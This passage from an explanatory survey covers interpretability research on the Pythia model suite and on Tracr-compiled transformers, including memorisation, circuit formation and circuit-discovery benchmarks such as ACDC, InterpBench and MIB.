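Another experiment asked whether models memorise more of what they read late in training, as several members of the team expected. A sequence counted as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. Biderman and colleagues tested the opening of every training sequence on the 12B model, in training order, and counted the memorised ones in each batch of 512. If memorised sequences occur at random, at a constant average of λ per batch, the probability of finding n of them follows the Poisson formula:

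P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

The counts fitted this formula very well, so the position of a text in training seems to make little difference to whether the model memorises it. A developer can't protect private text by putting it at the beginning of training. Biderman and colleagues suggest putting it there anyway, because the developer can then find out early whether the model is memorising it. The fit compares the overall spread of the counts, though, and could miss a slight drift over time.

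The third experiment tested whether accuracy depends on how often a term occurs in the training data. One task was to multiply a number from 0 to 99 by a number from 1 to 50. For each checkpoint, Biderman and colleagues counted how often the first number had appeared in the training data up to that point. They concluded that in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy begins to correlate with frequency after step 65,000, and called this a phase change.

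The Pythia paper's figures for multiplication show a more gradual change. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the most and least frequent tenths of the numbers when the prompt contains four worked examples.

| Step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
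| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The split between small and large models is clear, but the gap had already grown a lot by step 39,000. Without worked examples, the gap didn't grow in the 2.8B model and ended at 4.0 points. Frequent numbers such as 10 are also easier to multiply by, so frequency may not be the only cause.

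### Neurons and features in finished models

Many interpretability researchers used Pythia simply as a set of similar models in different sizes. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied neurons, the units inside an MLP that each produce one number per token, in seven Pythia models. They trained linear classifiers to detect more than 100 properties of text using only k neurons each, with k going from 256 down to 1. If a classifier can detect French from a single neuron, that neuron may be dedicated to French.

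They found such neurons for languages and programming languages, mostly in the middle layers. In Pythia 70M, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the 6.9B model, which has about 524,000 neurons, doing the same raised the loss by only 0.2%.

In early layers, by contrast, most neurons respond to many unrelated phrases. This lets a model represent more features than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each feature, which researchers call superposition. Three neurons in one layer each responded to "social security" and many other phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from the rest. Such neurons are easy to misinterpret from their strongest activations alone. One in Pythia 70M responds to "prime factors", among other phrases, but 16 of its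 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens were on German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to undo superposition in Pythia 70M and 410M. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a long list, or dictionary:

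c = ReLU(Mx + b),  x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is one direction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector c therefore records how strongly each feature is present, and x̂ is the reconstructed hidden state. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the numbers in c, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets the strength of this penalty. Pythia 70M's hidden state has 512 numbers, so a dictionary twice as long has 1,024 possible features.

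Cunningham and colleagues scored features by having GPT-4 describe each one from examples, then measuring how well a language model could predict the feature's activations from that description. The features scored well above individual neurons and other decompositions in the early layers, but the advantage almost disappeared by the last layer. Scores also varied a lot between features. The first five in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

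Activation patching on sentences like the John and Mary prompt gave better evidence. In Pythia 410M, Cunningham and colleagues needed to patch fewer dictionary features than principal components, a standard way to split data into directions, to move the output a given distance towards its target. With a stronger sparsity penalty, however, the dictionary reconstructed hidden states less accurately, and even patching many features left the output further from the target.

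### Watching circuits form

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) made more use of the checkpoints in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied four simple tasks, including the John and Mary test and one where the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For models from 70M to 2.8B parameters, they searched every checkpoint for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

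In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000, and the models could pick a later year immediately afterward. Heads that copy the correct name to the output appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned the John and Mary test. The 6.9B and 12B models learned that test at about the same pace as the 160M model.

Individual heads later gained or lost their roles, but the circuit's overall algorithm stayed the same. This suggests that findings about a circuit in one small, fully trained model may also apply to other model sizes and stages of training. But Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, which makes agreement across sizes more likely, and they left the two largest models out of the circuit search because it would have taken too much compute.

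Later work follows features as well as heads. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares checkpoints with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features for several checkpoints. It found that early features of Pythia 1B detect particular word pieces, such as the "-ans" in "vans", while later ones respond to grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This change continued after accuracy had levelled off.

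Two papers from autumn 2026 show that researchers still use the suite. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows the unembedding matrix through 32 checkpoints of three Pythia models. The matrix is easier to interpret because these models don't also use it as the input embedding. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses 19 checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B to study how hidden states change during training.

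Such studies are still unusual. *Position* (2026) argues that most mechanistic interpretability only describes finished models, and calls for more research on training. As a cautionary example, it cites neurons that respond to a single output class, which looked like a promising route to interpretability until later research showed that they were left over from early training.

### One training run per size

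Every result so far comes from one training run per model size and dataset, so a chance result of that run could be mistaken for a general pattern. Biderman and colleagues knew this, but estimated that 25 runs with different random seeds would cost about $10 million.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, supplied part of what was missing. They trained nine more runs at each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M, changing both the initial weights and the data order. Training turned out to be mostly stable. Models of every size began to give better than random answers around step 1,000, about when Tigges and colleagues saw induction heads appear, though van der Wal and colleagues didn't search for circuits in the new runs.

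Two of the ten 410M runs went wrong, with spikes in the loss and lower final accuracy. Even good runs of the same size can have almost the same accuracy and still disagree on many multiple-choice questions. Agreement between runs of the same size settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bias scores also varied widely, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable benchmarks. This variation makes the size of the effect in the pronoun experiment less certain.

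They also tried to predict bad runs by sorting checkpoints into five states based on statistics of the weights. State models fitted to the 31M, 70M and 160M runs predicted the final accuracy of the 410M runs almost perfectly, but the task was mostly to tell two bad runs from eight good ones. The prediction also needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, by which time stopping a bad run saves little compute.

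There are no extra seeds above 410M. The frequency effect appears only from 2.8B upwards, so nobody can check it this way.

### Weak models and an early release

Pythia models are weak by today's standards. The model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* lists scores of 25.9% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, and 0.3% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Pythia 12B gets 31.8% on the harder ARC science questions. None of the models has had the further training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. EleutherAI did not intend them for deployment, and they matched other open models of their size when they came out. They suit research on grammar, copying and memorisation, but studying long reasoning or deception requires stronger models.

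Studies from early 2023 may have used a preliminary version of Pythia, now called v0. EleutherAI later retrained the whole suite and, around the start of April 2023, replaced the old models with the new ones under the same names. In v0, three sizes used batches twice as large as the others, the two largest models had a different learning-rate schedule, and there were no checkpoints before step 1,000. EleutherAI had also renamed every model in January 2023, so "Pythia 19M" in an old paper refers to the size now called 70M.

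Benchmark scores hardly changed, and Biderman and colleagues reran all their experiments on the new models. But Gurnee and colleagues had used v0. Their general findings probably carry over, but a neuron they identify by layer and number may do something else in the current model. The v0 models are still available for anyone who wants to repeat the work exactly.

### The Pile after the copyright disputes

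Pythia's public training record is only useful while people can get the data. The Pile included Books3, a collection of books from a pirate site. After copyright disputes escalated in 2023, EleutherAI began to remove parts of the dataset. By September 2025, the Hugging Face page for EleutherAI's *pile* had a readme and a loading script but no data.

The exact training data remained available as token numbers. EleutherAI's *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled*, still online in February 2025, stores them in training order in 30 GB files. In July 2026, EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection still offered the corresponding data for the extra seeds. Anyone with the public tokenizer can turn the numbers back into text, so these files include the disputed books. Some universities and companies may not let their researchers use them, and EleutherAI might have to take them down.

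In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released a replacement dataset without the copyright problem, described in *The Common Pile v0.1*. Developers can train new models on it, but researchers can't use it to find out what text Pythia was trained on.

Researchers who want a stronger model than Pythia can use OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, which also has public training data and checkpoints. The Pythia readme lists it among the projects that Pythia inspired, along with LLM360's Amber and K2-65B. In 2024 Tigges and colleagues left OLMo out of their study because some checkpoints were missing. Two years later, *Learning to Read Out* used OLMo 2 7B to check its Pythia results on a model with a different architecture, a different tokenizer and a vocabulary about twice as large.

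## Tracr: transformers compiled from known programs

Nobody knows for certain what algorithm a trained model runs, so researchers can't check the circuits they have found in GPT-2 and Pythia against a known answer. If two methods find different circuits for the same task, patching experiments can support one but can't settle which is right.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a known program into a transformer's weights, the reverse of inferring a mechanism from the weights. The program therefore provides the ground truth about how the model works, and a researcher can apply an interpretability method to the weights and compare its explanation with the program.

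### RASP, a language for transformers

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to match the operations of a transformer. A RASP variable holds one value for each token position. The two built-in variables are `tokens`, which holds the input, and `indices`, which holds the positions, counted from 0.

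Two kinds of operation create new variables. An elementwise operation applies the same function at every position, as an MLP does. On the input "hello", for example, `3*indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as an attention head does. The select step determines which positions each position reads from. The aggregate step averages a variable over those positions. Suppose a variable holds 10, 20 and 30. If the first position selects only the first value, the second selects nothing and the third selects the first two, the result is 10, 0, 15.

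The main example in *Tracr* computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input x, a, c, x, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line makes each position select itself and everything before it. The third line averages the ones and zeros over the selected positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

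### From program to weights

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph with one node for each operation.
2. It lists every value that each variable could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum length are.
3. It translates each operation separately, turning elementwise operations into MLPs and select-aggregate operations into attention heads.
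4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each part comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves that subspace throughout the network.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

In step 3, Tracr builds the parts from a library of hand-designed blocks. Categorical variables have one dimension for each possible value, set to 1 for the current value and 0 for the rest. Numerical variables are stored as the value along a single dimension. An MLP that maps categories to categories is a lookup table, while one that maps numbers to numbers uses a piecewise approximation of the function.

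Attention is harder, because a softmax never gives a position exactly zero weight. Tracr gives each selected position a score of 1 and each unselected one 0, and adds a marker at the start of the text with a score of 1/2. It multiplies all the scores by 100. After exponentiation, each selected position has e⁵⁰ times the weight of the marker, so the selected positions share practically all the weight equally. If the program selects nothing, the marker gets that weight instead.

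The marker also lets an attention head count the selected positions. If the marker's score is 1, it has the same weight as each of the w selected positions, so its share of the attention is 1/(1 + w). An MLP can then recover w by inverting that share and subtracting 1. For example, a share of 1/4 means w is 3.

Tracr doesn't accept every RASP program as written. In RASP, a programmer can join two selections with "or", but adding two sets of attention scores gives 2 where both conditions hold and 1 where only one does. After the multiplication by 100, the positions with 2 get all the attention weight. The programmer therefore has to rewrite such a selection, usually by first combining the variables into pairs. With changes like this, Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper.

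### Inside the compiled model

The model for the "x" program has two layers and a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve of these hold the input. They record which token is present and its position, and one of them always holds 1, for use as a constant. At the position of the "a" in x, a, c, x, for instance, the dimensions `tokens:a` and `indices:1` both hold 1. The other two dimensions are for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, and the model fills them in as it runs:

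| Component | Writes to | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 0 | nothing | | | | |
| MLP, layer 0 | `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention, layer 1 | `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| MLP, layer 1 | nothing | | | | |

Two components are idle because a transformer layer always runs attention before its MLP, while this program needs the MLP first. The unembedding reads the answer from `frac_prevs`.

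### Shrinking 14 dimensions to 6

Trained models rarely give each variable its own dimension. They use superposition, as in Pythia's early layers, so the directions of different features overlap. This works if few features are active at once. For example, three features can fit in two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one is active with strength 1, projecting onto its own direction gives 1 and projecting onto either of the other two gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0.

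Lindner and colleagues used compiled models to study superposition where the features are known. They added one matrix W, which compresses everything the model's components write to the residual stream, and used its transpose to expand the stream when a component reads it. They froze all other weights and trained W to reproduce the original model's final output and its output at each layer.

The "x" program ran as well with 6 dimensions as with 14, and got worse below 6. In a version with 8 dimensions, the three features that matter most (the input token "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly had their own dimensions. The compressed model dropped the tokens a, b and c, which the program never needs to tell apart. It stored the positions in overlapping directions, which is safe because a token has only one position. `is_x` and the input token "x" also overlapped somewhat, as they carry nearly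 the same information.

A second program sorts a list of distinct numbers. It counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, which gives that number's place in the sorted list, and then moves it there. After compression the model was still almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The original stores the target place as a category, with one dimension for each place, while the compressed model seems to store it as a number along a single dimension.

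This is a problem for anyone who wants to use compressed models as test cases. Suppose an interpretability method reports that the model stores the target place as a number. That would be correct for the compressed model, but it would count as an error when checked against the compiler's labels. The program still describes the model's outputs, but no longer exactly how the model computes them, even though the training rewarded W for matching every layer.

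### Testing automated circuit discovery

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, were early users of Tracr as a test. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the slow search for a circuit by patching. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them, and works as follows:

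1. Start with the whole graph and choose a threshold.
2. Begin at the output and go backwards through the nodes.
3. For each edge into a node, replace what it carries with the value from a corrupted input, and measure how much further the model's output moves from the original.
4. If the change is below the threshold, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, keep it.

On the task where GPT-2 small must name a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

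Conmy and colleagues scored the method by running it with many thresholds and measuring how well it separated the known circuit's edges from the rest, where 1 is a perfect score. They filled the gaps between thresholds pessimistically, which can push a score below the 0.5 expected from guessing. They also tried setting deleted edges to zero instead of using corrupted values.

| Task | Model | Corrupted values | Zeros |
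|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation strings | trained | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Later year | trained | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| John and Mary | trained | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Fraction of "x" | compiled | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Reversing a list | compiled | 0.200 | 1.000 |

ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did badly on the same models when it used corrupted values. Zeros probably worked better because most activations in a compiled model are already zero, so zeroing an edge outside the circuit changes nothing.

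The pattern is the opposite on the trained models, so a researcher who tuned ACDC on compiled models would have picked the worse setting for trained ones. The trained models' scores are less certain, though, because their reference circuits come from earlier manual research, which may have missed some edges and wrongly included others. The advantage of corrupted values was also less consistent when Conmy and colleagues measured changes with each task's own score instead of the KL divergence.

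### Recovering the program from the weights

A compiler can also produce training data. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled each one, and trained a network to reconstruct the programs from the compiled weights. Their decompiler has the same kind of architecture as OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper, but takes weight matrices as input instead of audio.

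On 1,000 new programs, 26% of the decompiler's answers matched the original program exactly, and 73% behaved the same as the original. An answer that behaves the same may still describe the wrong mechanism, because two programs can give the same outputs by different methods. Exact matching is too strict a test, though, because different programs can compile to identical weights, and the decompiler then can't determine which one the researchers started from. The share of answers that correctly describe the mechanism is therefore between 26% and 73%.

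The method is far from practical use. The decompiler has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the models it decompiles, and it was trained only on Tracr's unusually tidy weights. Even a correct RASP program of 5 to 12 lines can take a person minutes to understand.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates transformers into a variant of RASP called D-RASP. It proves that a restricted class of D-RASP programs can compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP, a variant based on counting.

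### Does passing the test mean anything?

The main objection to Tracr is that its models are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, no features overlap, each feature lines up with a single dimension, and the models have no layer normalisation. An interpretability method could rely on these properties and then fail on a trained model.

Lindner and colleagues accept this and recommend treating a test on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) justify such a bar by reasoning that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on these much simpler ones. They conclude that compiled models are suitable for testing methods but not for developing them.

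Success on compiled models may not be even a minimum requirement for an interpretability method. Lindner and colleagues note that a method might rely on some property that only trained models have, so it could fail on compiled models and still be useful. ACDC with corrupted values may be an example, since it did well on the trained models and poorly on the compiled ones.

A more practical difficulty was that few people can write RASP. TracrBench is a collection of 121 RASP programs with their compiled models, ready to load in TransformerLens. Thurnherr and Scheurer hoped language models would write the programs, but GPT-4 Turbo could write only 57 of the 101 in their test set (56%), mostly easy ones, compared with 96% when it could use Python. They wrote the remaining RASP programs by hand. These results are from models of early 2024, so they are weak evidence of what current models could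 do.

### Trained models with known circuits

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained a new transformer to copy the mechanism of a compiled one, so that its weights would be realistic but its mechanism still known. They paired each head or MLP that the compiled model uses with one in the new model. During training, they replaced the activations of both components in a pair with their values from another input, and penalised the new model if its output differed from the compiled model's.

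Components outside the circuit can still do part of the computation, so Gupta and colleagues also replace the activations of these unpaired components and penalise any change in the output. They call this strict interchange intervention training. With the extra penalty, components outside the circuit had little effect on the output, and the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained model.

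InterpBench contains 86 such models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the John and Mary circuit. On the 16 models in the main evaluation, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, an older method that learns which components to keep. Earlier tests hadn't shown a clear difference between the two. ACDC did about as well as edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates the effect of patching each edge from gradients taken at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. Plain edge attribution patching, which uses the gradient at only one point, did poorly.

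The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the models. They continued until the models matched the compiled mechanism perfectly on validation data, which left very small gradients, and the methods that performed poorly rely on gradients. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, components outside the circuit did affect the output. They note that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but also that zero-ablation is widely considered unreliable. The models are also very small, and each does only one task.

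### Measuring circuits without an answer key

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark moves closer to real language models, and mostly gives up ground truth to do so. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods on four tasks and five models, only one of which has a known circuit. For the other four, including GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, they keep the proposed circuit, patch everything else with corrupted values, and compute

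f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is a logit difference like the one in the John and Mary test. A circuit that behaves like the full model scores 1. They repeat this for circuits of many sizes and measure how far f is from 1 overall, so that a lower result is better.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average. Exact patching, which tests each edge individually instead of estimating its effect, was the best method on GPT-2 small's John and Mary task, with a distance of 0.02 compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Surprisingly, it did worse than random guessing on the model with the known circuit. It scored 0.28 there, compared with 0.44 for random guessing and 0.81 for the best method, where higher is better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is so slow, and that testing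 edges one at a time can miss how they work together. With only one known circuit, it is hard to tell how general the failure is.

A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. For example, to add 17 + 25, the model has to carry a 1 because the units add up to 12. The test replaces the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the carry with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the method has found the right place, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

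Distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the hidden state using the hypothesised algorithm as a guide, gave the best results. Sparse autoencoders, which Cunningham and colleagues had used on Pythia, did no better than the plain dimensions of the hidden state. This result matters because sparse autoencoders are popular, but the comparison favours distributed alignment search, which is trained on the variable it has to find.

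The benchmark was the basis of a public competition later that year. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants improved circuit discovery by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects. Methods that used nonlinear functions did substantially better at finding variables.

### Problems in the answer keys

Known circuits can also be used to train circuit-discovery methods. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained one network on 25 models with known circuits and tested it on 16 others. Its median score for identifying circuit edges was 0.946, where 1 is perfect. But a method they fitted to each model separately, without using any known circuits, reached 0.950, so the experiment doesn't show an advantage from learning across models.

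Tan and colleagues' check of the existing benchmarks may be more useful. Of the 84 InterpBench models they considered, 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others, and one more was defective. An average over the whole collection therefore counts a few circuits many times. They also applied strict interchange intervention training to 30 TracrBench programs. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the new models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour, which left eight usable models.

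Other recent work uses compiled programs to separate a model's behavior from its mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) trains networks of different sizes to share the mechanism of one compiled model, so one interpretation should be correct for all of them.

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) does the reverse. It compiles two programs that detect an "a" followed directly by a "b". One checks for the pair with a single joint rule, and the other checks for each letter separately and combines the results. The two models agree at all 98 positions across every possible sequence of one to four letters, so their outputs on these sequences can't be used to tell them apart. The paper rescales a component's output along two directions in the residual stream and records how the model responds. The directions of these responses distinguish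 the two mechanisms.
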